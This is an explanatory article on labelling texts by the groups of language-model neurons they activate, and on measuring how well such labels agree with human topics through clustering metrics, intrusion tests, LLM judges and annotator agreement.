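# Labelling texts by the neuron groups they activate in language models, and how well the labels match human topics

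## What does it mean to label a text by the neurons it activates?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a text, its smallest computing units, called neurons, produce numbers, some of which are higher for football reports than for tax law. Researchers use such differences to sort documents. They find groups of neurons that respond strongly to the same texts, give each group a name, such as "sport", and apply that name to any new text on which the group responds strongly. The procedure resembles topic modelling, a family of statistical methods that find recurring themes in a collection from its word counts, but it uses the model's internal activity instead. Whether the labels agree with the topics a human reader would choose depends a good deal on choices that researchers make before they name the groups.

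### From tokens to a table

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Harvard" is a single token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which each of its layers then revises in turn. Part of a layer, called attention, moves information between positions, so the numbers for "bank" can depend on an earlier "river". The rest of the layer is a feed-forward block (called an "MLP" in many papers), which works on each position separately.

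A neuron here is a unit of the feed-forward block. It multiplies the numbers that represent a token by its learned weights, adds up the results and an offset, and puts the sum through a simple curve. Its activation on that token is a = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of numbers for the token, w is the neuron's weights, b is its offset, and σ is the curve. In the simplest case, σ turns every negative sum into zero. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give the convention that a neuron "fires" when its activation is positive. Many current models use a gated variant in which each neuron multiplies two such sums together, so its activation can fall well below zero.

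The smallest model Gurnee and colleagues studied has 70 million learned weights and about 12,000 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion weights and about 524,000 neurons. A thousand-token article therefore produces over 500 million activations in the largest model. A longer article produces more, so two articles cannot be compared number by number.

The usual remedy is to average over tokens. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, take the absolute value of a neuron's activation on every token of a text and compute the mean:

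A(neuron, text) = (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_T|) / T

where T is the number of tokens. They also rescale each neuron across all texts to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, since a few neurons with habitually large outputs would otherwise swamp the rest. The result is a table with one row per neuron and one column per text.

Averaging a neuron's activations can hide exactly what it responds to. Gurnee and colleagues note that a neuron with a high average on French texts might respond to French in general, only to French nouns, or only to French verbs, and the average cannot separate these cases. Other summaries also lose information. Tang and colleagues, in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), record how often a neuron's activation exceeds zero, which ignores how large it is. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) objects that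 this count also discards all negative values, and reports neurons whose negative values distinguish English from other languages.

Taking absolute values keeps the negative activations but mixes them with the positive ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) finds that a gated neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations correspond to nearly unrelated patterns in the input, so it counts each neuron as two units. If this is right, a mean of absolute values combines two different responses before the neurons are grouped.

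### Group scores, single labels and mixtures

Yu and colleagues define a group's score on a text as the average of its neurons' values in that text's column. The invented example below uses the same definition. It has six neurons in two groups and three texts: a match report, a court ruling on visas, and a news story about a footballer who was refused a work permit. To make the example easier to read, the values are plain averages between 0 and 1, without the rescaling.

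| | Match report | Visa ruling | Footballer's permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 (sport group) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Neuron 2 (sport group) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Neuron 3 (sport group) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 4 (immigration law group) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Neuron 5 (immigration law group) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 6 (immigration law group) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Sport score** | **0.8** | **0.1** | **0.6** |
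| **Immigration law score** | **0.3** | **0.8** | **0.5** |

If each text gets only one label, it is labelled with the group that has the highest score. The match report gets "sport" and the ruling gets "immigration law", and both labels fit. The third text also gets "sport", because it scores 0.6 for sport and 0.5 for immigration law, so someone searching the collection for immigration cases will miss it.

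A mixture keeps both scores. Dividing each score by the column's total gives the permit story 55 per cent sport and 45 per cent immigration law, against 73 and 27 for the match report. These percentages stop making sense after the rescaling, because scores can then be negative, but the plain list of scores still works. Another option is to apply a threshold to the undivided scores. At 0.5 the permit story carries both labels, and at 0.55 it carries only "sport", so the choice of threshold must also be justified. A mixture is the same whether the story spends its first half on football and its second on the law, or combines the two in every sentence.

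Yu and colleagues assign each text and each neuron to exactly one group. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. They say it captures a text's primary function, and that the scores can afterwards show which other groups the text draws on.

### Four steps that papers often run together

The example covers only one task, assigning texts to neuron groups that have already been defined and named. A full study requires three more.

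Any clustering method that puts similar rows of the table together can form the groups, and co-clustering methods group the rows and columns at the same time. Each group is at first only a list of neuron numbers. To name it, a person, or more often now a second language model, looks at the texts on which the group scores highest and proposes a phrase. Researchers then assign texts to the groups, including texts that weren't used to form them, and check the assignments against an independent judgement, such as categories that people chose.

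Each step can fail while the others succeed. Suppose a group responds to sport in general, but its highest-scoring texts are all about football. The namer labels it "football", and every rugby report that activates the group will be mislabelled, even though the group correctly detects sport.

Yu and colleagues name each neuron group using a language model's summaries of the texts that activate it strongly. Separately, they train a simple classifier to predict a text's known category from its group scores, and measure its accuracy on unseen texts. This is a reasonable test of whether the scores carry information about the categories, but it doesn't test whether the names are right. The classifier never uses the names, so swapping "Mathematics" and "Writing" would not change its accuracy.

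### What a topic model does

Topic models were forming topics and assigning them to texts long before anyone tried this with neurons. The standard example is latent Dirichlet allocation, which Blei and colleagues introduced in 2003 and which *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) explains step by step. It treats every text as a mixture of topics, and every topic as a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It models each text as if a random process had produced it. The process first draws the text's topic shares, which add up to one, from a Dirichlet distribution. Then, for each word position, it draws a topic according to those shares and a word according to that topic's probabilities. The probability of a given word is therefore a weighted sum over the topics. If a text is 55 per cent sport and 45 per cent law, and "goal" has probability 0.02 under sport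 and 0.001 under law, then the chance that any one word is "goal" is 0.55 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.001, or about 1.1 per cent. To fit the model, an algorithm uses only the documents to search for topics and shares that make the observed words probable. Each topic comes out as a ranked word list, perhaps "match, goal, season", and a person still has to name it "sport".

A neuron group plays the role of a topic, and a text's group scores play the role of its topic shares. The analogy is inexact because topic shares belong to an explicit probability model, whereas a group score is just an average. Girrbach and Akata extend the analogy to sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal numbers from a few active features.

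Activations have a clear advantage over latent Dirichlet allocation because they can depend on a word's context. Latent Dirichlet allocation ignores word order and counts the word "return" the same way wherever it appears. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activates on "return" only in Go programs.

### Topic, task, language and format

The Go neuron responds to text written in Go, but "written in Go" is not really a topic, because a topic is what a text is about. A recipe in French, a blog post about the same dish, and a request to translate the recipe are all about cookery, yet they differ in language, format and the task they set the model. A neuron group could respond to the topic or to any of these other features.

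Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a very large collection of web pages by topic (subject matter) and by format (style, intent and venue), with 24 categories for each. Their own paper, for example, would fall under "Science & Technology" by topic and "Academic Writing" by format. They found that topic and format were close to independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10. This measure is 0 when knowing one label doesn't help predict the other and 1 when it fully determines the other. They also clustered the pages automatically, using numerical summaries from a separate model that specialises in representing whole documents. Those clusters followed topic (0.46) much more than format (0.13). This gives some hope that clusters of feed-forward activations will also match topics, but the result may not carry over because document summaries are a different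 kind of data.

There are good reasons to doubt that these labels name topics. Yu and colleagues write of discovering the topics of their input texts, but the groups they found have names such as "Algorithmic Programming", "Translation" and "Writing". These are tasks, and a task such as translation can involve a text on any subject. Task names are unsurprising because the texts came from a collection of instructions for chat models. With 20 groups instead of 10, "Writing" splits into creative, formal and professional writing, which are closer to formats.

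A text's language also strongly affects which neurons it activates. *Language-Specific Neurons* identifies neurons that activate mainly for one or two languages, and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* finds neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that distinguish Chinese and Japanese, as a pair, from five other languages. If most of the Japanese texts in a collection were about cookery, a group of Japanese-language neurons would score high on those texts, and a namer could easily call the group "cookery".

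Some groups have even less to do with subject matter. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and linked neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. They found thousands of candidate groups, and the ones they describe handle grammar, word endings, closing brackets, copying a name from earlier in the text, and arithmetic. One group consists of six neurons, out of 86,016 in the layers concerned, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The method favoured groups like these to some degree, because they examined only the last token of each prompt and the neurons' effect on the next one. A table of whole-text averages would probably hide the "an" group, but it might well keep a group that completes the closing tags of web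 pages, which would then sort texts by format.

A neuron that seems to follow a topic does not always do so. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. Most of the neurons they show respond to anything connected with the sport, so they are topic neurons. The exception is the hockey neuron, which appears to respond to Canada.

### Why groups rather than single neurons

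Even if some neurons respond to a particular sport, single neurons make unreliable labels because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Gurnee and colleagues show a real neuron that activates on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other fragments. Suppose neuron 6 in the table above responds to both the section numbers in legal citations and football scores. If we used it alone as a legal label, the match report (0.8) would score higher than the visa ruling (0.7). If we average it with neurons 4 and 5, which don't respond to football scores, its response to them has little effect on the result.

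The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and collaborators developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each one over several neurons and uses each neuron for many things. A thousand neurons can represent only a thousand things if each has its own neuron, but they form over 166 million different sets of three. Overlapping sets interfere with one another, and according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the scheme works only if few of the things occur in any one input and the model can tolerate some confusion.

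Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like a group of neurons that identifies a phrase more precisely than any of its members does alone. Three neurons in the same layer all activate on "social security" and mostly stay low when only one of the two words is present. Each also activates on many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens that the researchers observed, because the neurons' other meanings differ and so do not add up. This is the best argument for working with groups, but it also shows that a group will fail if its members share a second meaning, because averaging preserves that meaning too.

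A simpler reason to group neurons, unrelated to superposition, is that a broad topic may be the sum of narrow ones. If a model has separate neurons for football, baseball and hockey but no single neuron for sport, those three neurons together form a sport group.

Feldhus and Kopf present polysemanticity as a consequence of superposition, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, more cautiously calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. It cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For labelling texts, the cause matters less than how common polysemanticity is, and the evidence on that is mixed. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats it as widespread. It splits each neuron's responses into separate meanings, rather than grouping neurons,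 and describes each one. These descriptions match the activations better than single-pass explanations do. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects, which would be odd if single neurons were severely polysemantic.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results may reconcile the two. They find that a neuron can be about as specific to one concept at its very highest activations as the learned features that researchers built to replace neurons, but that it is polysemantic over its wider range. An average over a whole text includes moderate activations from that wider range, so the table of neurons by texts contains much of the ambiguity that would be missed by looking only at each neuron's few strongest examples.

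## How can agreement with human topics be measured?

Suppose every text in a collection is labelled with the neuron group that scored highest on it and with the topic a person chose for it. A researcher can measure agreement by comparing how the two labellings divide the collection. She can't count matching labels, because the groups have only numbers, not topic names. Papers on topic models mostly use purity, normalised mutual information or the adjusted Rand index for this comparison. The choice matters because a worthless grouping can get a perfect score on one of these measures and zero on another. If nobody has labelled the texts, researchers can ask people, or increasingly language models, to judge the topics directly.

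### Comparing two divisions of the same texts

Take 12 texts, four each on sport, politics and science, which some method has sorted into three clusters:

| | Sport | Politics | Science | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Cluster B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Cluster C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Purity is the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. Here it is (4 + 3 + 3) / 12, or 0.83. Purity never falls when a cluster splits into smaller ones, and it reaches 1 when every text has its own cluster, even though nothing has been grouped. *TopicMerge* (Raffel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a purity of 0.62 for a set of summaries of US congressional bills divided into 30 clusters, and 0.72 for the same set divided into 80. This makes it hard to use purity to compare methods that produce different numbers of clusters.

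One fix is a measure called P1, which scores each cluster on both precision (how much of the cluster is on the topic) and recall (how much of the topic is in the cluster). For sport, cluster A has a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 4/4, with a harmonic mean of 0.89. P1 takes the highest harmonic mean each cluster reaches for any topic and averages these values, weighted by cluster size. The result is 0.83 for the example but only 0.40 when each text is its own cluster.

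The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of texts instead. Twelve texts make 66 pairs. The clusters and the human topics agree on a pair if both put the two texts together or both keep them apart. In the example 12 pairs are together in both and 41 are apart in both, so they agree on 53 of 66 pairs, or 0.80. This is the plain Rand index, and it is too generous, since most pairs end up apart under almost any division into small clusters. If we shuffled the texts among clusters of the same sizes, we would expect agreement on 0.60 of the pairs anyway. The adjusted index removes that share:

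ARI = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.803 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) ≈ 0.51

If each text has its own cluster, the two divisions still agree on the 48 pairs that differ in topic. Shuffling doesn't change that number, so the expected agreement is also 48 pairs and the ARI is 0.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a text's cluster reduces uncertainty about its topic. The uncertainty in a set of labels is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of texts with each label. For three equally common topics, H is 1.58 bits. In cluster A, where four of the five texts are about sport, the uncertainty about topic is 0.72 bits. It is 0.81 bits in B and zero in C. The average, weighted by cluster size, is 0.57 bits, so knowing the cluster removes about 1.01 bits. Dividing this reduction by the mean of the uncertainties in the topic labels (1.58 bits) and the cluster labels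 (1.55 bits) gives an NMI of 0.65.

| Grouping of the 12 texts | Purity | P1 | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters A, B and C | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| One cluster per text | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| No text misplaced, but sport split into two pairs | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The real clusters and the useless ones have nearly the same NMI. Some researchers divide by the geometric mean of the two uncertainties instead of the ordinary mean, which gives the useless grouping the higher score, 0.66 to 0.65. NMI is not corrected for chance, so it favours large numbers of clusters, though less strongly than purity does.

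The ARI is the safest of these measures, but it is also biased, as the last row of the table shows. A method that separates football from rugby scores lower, even if every reader would find the split sensible. The ARI also needs each text to have a single neuron label and a single human label. If the neuron label for the story about the footballer's work permit is "sport" and the human label is "immigration law", the ARI counts this as a full disagreement, however close the two group scores were.

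These biases can reverse the ranking of two methods. On Wikipedia articles, Raffel and colleagues report a P1 of 0.74 for TopicGPT, which asks a language model for topics, and 0.72 for latent Dirichlet allocation. But latent Dirichlet allocation has the higher ARI, 0.63 compared with 0.60 for TopicGPT. Their own method has the best ARI in the comparison, 0.71 on Wikipedia and 0.42 on the congressional bills, which gives some idea of what a good score is.

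A score also depends on which human labels a researcher picks. Raffel and colleagues compared topics with 15 broad Wikipedia categories. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) built topic models from sparse autoencoder features and used 279 narrow categories. With these, latent Dirichlet allocation got a P1 of only 0.44. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the number of topics, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. Zheng and colleagues also tested eight models on short Reddit comments that people had labelled with 28 emotions, and none had an NMI above 0.08. These low scores may not mean the topics are poor, because the labels describe a comment's emotion rather than its subject.

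### What a classifier's accuracy measures

Yu and colleagues trained a classifier that uses all of a text's group scores at once, so they did not have to decide which group matches which topic. Such a classifier can be highly accurate even if no group corresponds to a single human topic.

In a hypothetical example, two neuron groups are scored on the same 12 texts, four each on sport, politics and science. Sport texts score high on both groups, politics texts only on the first, and science texts only on the second. A classifier can easily learn that two high scores mean sport and label every text correctly, even though neither group is specific to sport. If we instead label each text by its highest-scoring group, the politics texts go to one cluster, the science texts go to the other, and small differences in score decide where each sport text goes. With two sport texts in each cluster, the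 ARI is 0.37, while the classifier's accuracy is 100 per cent.

Low accuracy is easier to interpret than high accuracy. If a well-trained linear classifier can't recover the topics from the group scores, then choosing the highest-scoring group and looking up its topic won't recover them either, because a linear classifier could have learned that rule. High accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because averages over random sets of neurons may also carry a good deal of information about a text. To claim a one-to-one match, a researcher should fix the topic of each group on one set of texts and then count correct labels on another, with no further training.

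### Asking people about the topics

These methods all require texts that already have human labels. Often there are none, because researchers usually run a topic model to find out what an unlabelled collection contains. In that case, they show people the topics themselves.

In the simplest version, a rater sees the ten most probable words of a topic and scores how related they are, usually from 1 to 3. However, "related" can mean different things to different raters. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) replaced this rating with a task that has a right answer. In their word intrusion test, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder in random order and has to pick out the intruder. The intruder must be improbable in this topic but probable in another, since a word that was rare everywhere might stand out just because it is rare. Hoyle, Goel and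 colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* and show an item with the words "painting", "paintings", "casualties", "painter", "literary" and "poems". Most readers will pick "casualties". A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, and guessing would give about one in six.

Chang and colleagues used topic intrusion to test whether the model gives its topics to the right texts, which word intrusion doesn't measure. A person reads part of a document and sees several topics. The model gives all but one of them a large share of the document, and the person tries to find the exception, called the intruder. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the intruder's share to the chosen topic's share, so worse mistakes get lower scores. If the person finds the intruder, the two shares are equal and the score is 0. If the intruder has a share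 of 1 per cent and the person chooses a topic with 40 per cent, the score is log(0.01/0.40), or about −3.7.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model in this way. At the time, researchers usually judged a topic model by how well it predicted the words of unseen documents. Models that predicted better sometimes had topics that made less sense to people, and Hoyle and colleagues (2021) describe this as a negative correlation. Methods that find neuron groups also optimise some statistical quantity, and a good value of that quantity is no evidence that people will recognise the groups.

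Neither test transfers directly to neuron groups, because a neuron group has no list of probable words. A researcher has to show something else, such as the group's highest-scoring texts plus one text from another group. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem with their features and used a short written description of each feature in place of a word.

### Coherence scores that disagree with people

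Human tests are slow and expensive, so the field looked for a formula that would predict their results. The usual choice is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large reference collection. For two words with probabilities P(a) and P(b) that occur together with probability P(a, b), it is

NPMI = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

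If each of two words appears in 1 per cent of the ten-word windows in the collection, and both appear in 0.1 per cent of them, the pair occurs ten times as often as it would by chance. Its normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is then log 10 / log 1000, or 0.33. Words that appear together as often as they would by chance get 0, and words that always appear together get 1. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

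Early studies found that NPMI correlated with human ratings and intrusion scores for classical models such as latent Dirichlet allocation. Researchers then relied on NPMI for neural topic models, whose topics look quite different. Hoyle and colleagues (2021) examined forty papers that introduced neural topic models. All of them claimed more coherent topics than earlier methods without running a systematic test with people.

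They then trained latent Dirichlet allocation and two neural models on Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics each, and recruited at least 15 people per topic for both the rating and the intrusion task. One of the neural models, D-VAE, scored clearly highest on NPMI. In the human evaluations, D-VAE did better on intrusion but latent Dirichlet allocation did better on ratings, and the differences were small. The automatic scores correlated modestly with the human ones, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

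The more useful figure for someone choosing between two models is how often the automatic score shows a difference that human judgements don't. Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics from their pool and treated them as the output of two models. Even with the best automatic scores, about a fifth of the significant differences did not appear in the human judgements, and with many common settings the share was a third or more.

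This is partly because NPMI gives high scores to obscure topics. A list of stock-market abbreviations from the *Times*, such as "inc", "6mo", "earns" and "otc", had an NPMI of 0.56, among the highest, and an average human rating of 1.60 out of 3. A topic about city government, with words such as "mayor", "officials" and "county", had an NPMI of only 0.09, yet every person found its intruder. People reported knowing the words in more than 90 per cent of cases for two of the models but only 70 per cent for D-VAE.

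Human intrusion tests can also miss consistent topics whose words are united by the kind of document they come from. One topic contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker" and "weeks", which look unrelated until one realises that they come from property listings. Only 23 per cent of people found the intruder, and a topic made of words from obituaries did equally badly. A neuron group that responds to a document format might fail an intrusion test for the same reason, even if it picks out that format perfectly.

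### Asking people to use the category

People who use a topic model read a topic's word list and some of its texts, decide what the texts have in common, and apply that category to other texts. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) turns this process into a test. An annotator reads seven texts and 15 keywords from a topic and writes a label for them. The annotator then sees seven more texts, chosen to range from high to low on the model's score for that topic, and rates how well each one fits the label from 1 to 5. Finally, the annotator ranks those seven texts by how well they represent the category. If the topic is sound, the annotator's order should resemble the model's.

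This test suits neuron groups better than the older tests do because it needs only a score for each text, which a neuron group provides. Hoyle and colleagues regard the keywords as optional. The test also reveals when a group's highest-scoring texts share an obvious theme but its middle-scoring texts do not, a failure that can't be seen from word lists.

The researchers applied it to eight topics from each of three models, on Wikipedia articles and again on congressional bills, with at least four annotators per topic. Annotators generally agreed with each other more than with the model. Latent Dirichlet allocation, by then over twenty years old, did better than both newer models. NPMI did not help, since the correlation between its ranking of the topics and the human ranking was between −0.18 and 0.01.

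Hoyle and colleagues also gave the tasks to language models. To test whether a model could replace a human annotator, they left out one annotator at a time and checked whether the model's answers or that annotator's were closer to everyone else's, with a small allowance in the model's favour. On single documents, the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was as good as or better than the left-out annotator was 0.56 to 0.71, depending on the task and collection. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability was only 0.22 on the task of judging how well Wikipedia articles fit a topic. Each LLM judge therefore has to be checked against people separately.

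These models also stand in for only one annotator, a problem that a better judge would not solve. Hoyle and colleagues point out that disagreement among annotators is a strong sign of a bad topic. When people disagreed, the topic was usually too broad or mixed several themes. A single judge gives a confident answer for such a topic, with no disagreement to show that the topic is bad.

### The topic judge

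Zheng and colleagues needed a test that could compare topics made of words with topics made of features. NPMI can't do this because its values depend on the vocabulary, so they devised topic judge, a tournament between topic models in which a language model decides each match.

Each match compares two models on a randomly chosen document, using the one or two topics that each model ranks highest for that document. The topics appear either as lists (the top words, or the descriptions of the top features) or as one-sentence summaries written by a language model. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the document and both sets of topics, with instructions to prefer the set that better captures the document's general meaning, including its subject matter, emotional content and style. It gives a short reason and then answers "A", "B" or "tie". Zheng and colleagues ran 100 matches for each pair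 of models. Eight models form 28 pairs, so each collection required 2,800 matches for each way of displaying the topics.

They turned the results into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results. It gives each topic model m a strength π and assumes that

P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^−(π_m − π_n))

An algorithm then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Zheng and colleagues convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, with an average of 1500. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 per cent, and a lead of 200 points means 76 per cent. Counting wins would give the same order if every pair played equally often and there were no ties. The formula is more useful when some pairs meet more often than others, as they did when people replaced the judge.

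For that check, Zheng and colleagues recruited 68 adults with at least a bachelor's-level education in English and used two of the study's eight collections, Wikipedia articles and poems. In each of ten tasks, participants read a document and ranked the topics that five randomly chosen models had assigned to it. Each ranking yields ten pairwise results, which the researchers used to compute human Elo scores. They compared these with GPT-4.1's scores separately for each collection and each way of displaying the topics. The four rank correlations were between 0.76 and 0.95, and they conclude that the judge is a reliable proxy for human preferences.

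That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. Each correlation compares only eight pairs of numbers, one pair per topic model. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.76 over eight items is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. The correlations also compare averages, so GPT-4.1's judgements could differ from people's on a large share of individual documents and still put the models in much the same order. The check therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1's judgement of a single text can be trusted. The order also differed in some cases. For summarised topics on poems, BERTopic (a method that clusters numerical summaries of documents) came first in people's judgements and fourth in GPT-4.1's.

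The other six collections had no human check, including the congressional bills, where a lay reader and a language model might well differ most. Zheng and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 instead of people for rating and intrusion tests, which the study with 68 people did not cover. Hoyle and colleagues (2025) say earlier attempts to automate those two tests had mixed success.

Topic judge also has limitations that more participants wouldn't fix. Its scores are relative, so the top-scoring model may only be the best of eight poor ones. It measures whether a topic suits a given document, but not whether the topic is also assigned to documents it doesn't suit. A model with a separate topic for every document would do very well, as it would on purity, although Zheng and colleagues limit this risk by using a fixed number of topics for each collection. Because the judge considers style and emotion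 as well as subject, a win doesn't show that the topics match human topics in the narrow sense.

### How far people agree with one another

All these scores treat human judgement as the standard, but people don't fully agree with each other. Hoyle and colleagues (2025) measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was between 0.44 and 0.74 for Wikipedia topics, depending on the task and the topic model, and between 0.31 and 0.49 for the congressional bills.

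To test whether low agreement came from unreliable people or bad topics, the researchers built six clusters directly from Wikipedia's own categories and ran the same tasks on them. Alpha rose to 0.80 for judging fit and 0.86 for ranking, still noticeably short of 1 even though the clusters came from human categories. From this rise, they conclude that low agreement is usually due to a poor topic rather than a badly defined task. This is convincing for Wikipedia, but they had no such reference clusters for the bills, where the low figures may partly reflect how hard it is for people without a legal background to sort legislation.

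Other judgements about topics show similar limits. In the 2021 study, each person's scores correlated with the mean of the other people's scores at 0.75 on average. *Automatic Labelling of Topics with Neural Embeddings* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2016) asked people to rate possible names for a topic from 0 to 3. Even the best name for each topic averaged just under 2.5 for topics from blogs and books.

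Disagreement between readers limits the score that any method can be expected to reach, but this limit can be higher than the readers' agreement with each other. Suppose that each text has a correct topic, and that two readers each find it 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 81 per cent of the texts, but a perfect method would score 90 per cent against either reader. For correlations, if two annotators' scores correlate at r, a method's expected correlation with either of them cannot exceed √r. With r = 0.5, the limit is 0.71. Averaging the scores of four annotators raises it to 0.89 by removing some of the noise.

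This is one reason a language model can appear to beat a human annotator, as GPT-4o mini did. A judge that labels more consistently than a typical annotator will be closer to the average of the others, even if it understands the texts no better. For the same reason, a method that scores well above the ceiling has probably picked up the habits of particular annotators or had access to their labels.

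The ARI of 0.42 on congressional bills is hard to interpret for the same reason. If two careful people independently sorting the bills into the same official categories reached 0.9, then 0.42 would be a poor result, but if they reached only 0.5, there would be little room for improvement. The agreement figures from *ProxAnn* don't show which is the case, because they measure how people judged model-produced topics, not how consistently people assign the official labels. Studies that test neuron groups against human topics should therefore have at least two people independently label a sample of the texts, and report their agreement using the same measure as for the neuron groups.

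## What do clusters of activation patterns contain?

The simplest way to look for topics in a model's activity is to record the activation pattern of each word or text, treat it as a point in space, group the points that lie close together, and read the inputs in each group. This method clusters the inputs (the columns in the table of neurons and texts) rather than the neurons (the rows), so a cluster doesn't show which neurons made its inputs' patterns similar.

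Most published studies cluster words in context, not whole texts, so each occurrence of a word is a separate point. They use the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, which combines the output of the feed-forward neurons with that of attention. The results show what kinds of similarity a model's internal numbers reflect, but they are only indirect evidence about neuron groups.

### Two ways to form clusters

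K-means needs the number of clusters, K, in advance. It starts from K centres, often random points from the data. It then assigns every point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points, repeating both steps until no point changes cluster.

Each step never raises the total squared distance between points and centres, but the procedure can still stop at a poor solution. For example, suppose one neuron has activations of 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10 on five texts, and K is 2. From starting centres at 1 and 10, k-means ends with {1, 2, 5} and {9, 10}, with a total of 9.2. From starting centres at 1 and 2, it ends with {1, 2} and {5, 9, 10}, with a total of 14.5. Researchers therefore usually run it from several starts and keep the result with the lowest total.

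Agglomerative clustering begins with every point in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. Under Ward's criterion, it always chooses the merger that adds least to the total squared distance. The increase is

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × d²

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two clusters and d is the distance between their means. In the example, it merges 1 with 2 and 9 with 10, at a cost of 0.5 each. Adding 5 to the low pair would then cost 8.2 and adding it to the high pair 13.5, so 5 joins the low pair. The mergers form a tree, and cutting it at different heights gives narrower or broader clusters.

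Neither method finds the right number of clusters by itself, and both return clusters even when the data contain no real groups.

### A thousand clusters in BERT

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) is an early, large inventory of such clusters. BERT is a Google model that learned to fill in missing words, not to continue a text. The researchers ran 250,000 sentences from 2018 news through its 12 layers. They had to cut the data down because Ward's method compares all pairs of points, which takes about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 points. They dropped function words, words that occurred once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 word occurrences. The clusters therefore describe fairly rare words, many of them probably names.

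They divided each layer's points into 1,000 clusters, a number they chose by trial. The usual methods for choosing the number did not help. A follow-up by much the same team, *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), reports that one method pointed to ever more clusters and another to just ten.

Three annotators then examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer. They viewed a word cloud for each cluster, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged whether the cluster was meaningful. If it was, they gave it one or more labels that ran from general to specific, such as "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey". They also judged whether the cluster would still be meaningful if it were merged with its neighbour in the tree.

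In the final assessment, 243 of the 279 clusters (87 per cent) were judged meaningful, as were 142 of the 187 possible mergers (76 per cent). Of the 174 labels, 152 concerned meaning. Some of these, such as cricket, wine and weather disasters, could serve as topics, but others, such as first names, months of the year and numbers below one hundred, could not. One pair of neighbouring clusters contained decimal numbers, with percentages in one and sums of money in the other.

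The 87 per cent figure is generous. The instructions let annotators accept any similarity of meaning, grammar or spelling, so a cluster of hyphenated words counted as meaningful. Six linguists annotated the clusters, according to *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022), which describes the annotation platform. Linguists are better than most readers at noticing suffixes and sentence positions. Dalvi and colleagues don't report how often annotators found a meaning in randomly assembled words, so there is no baseline.

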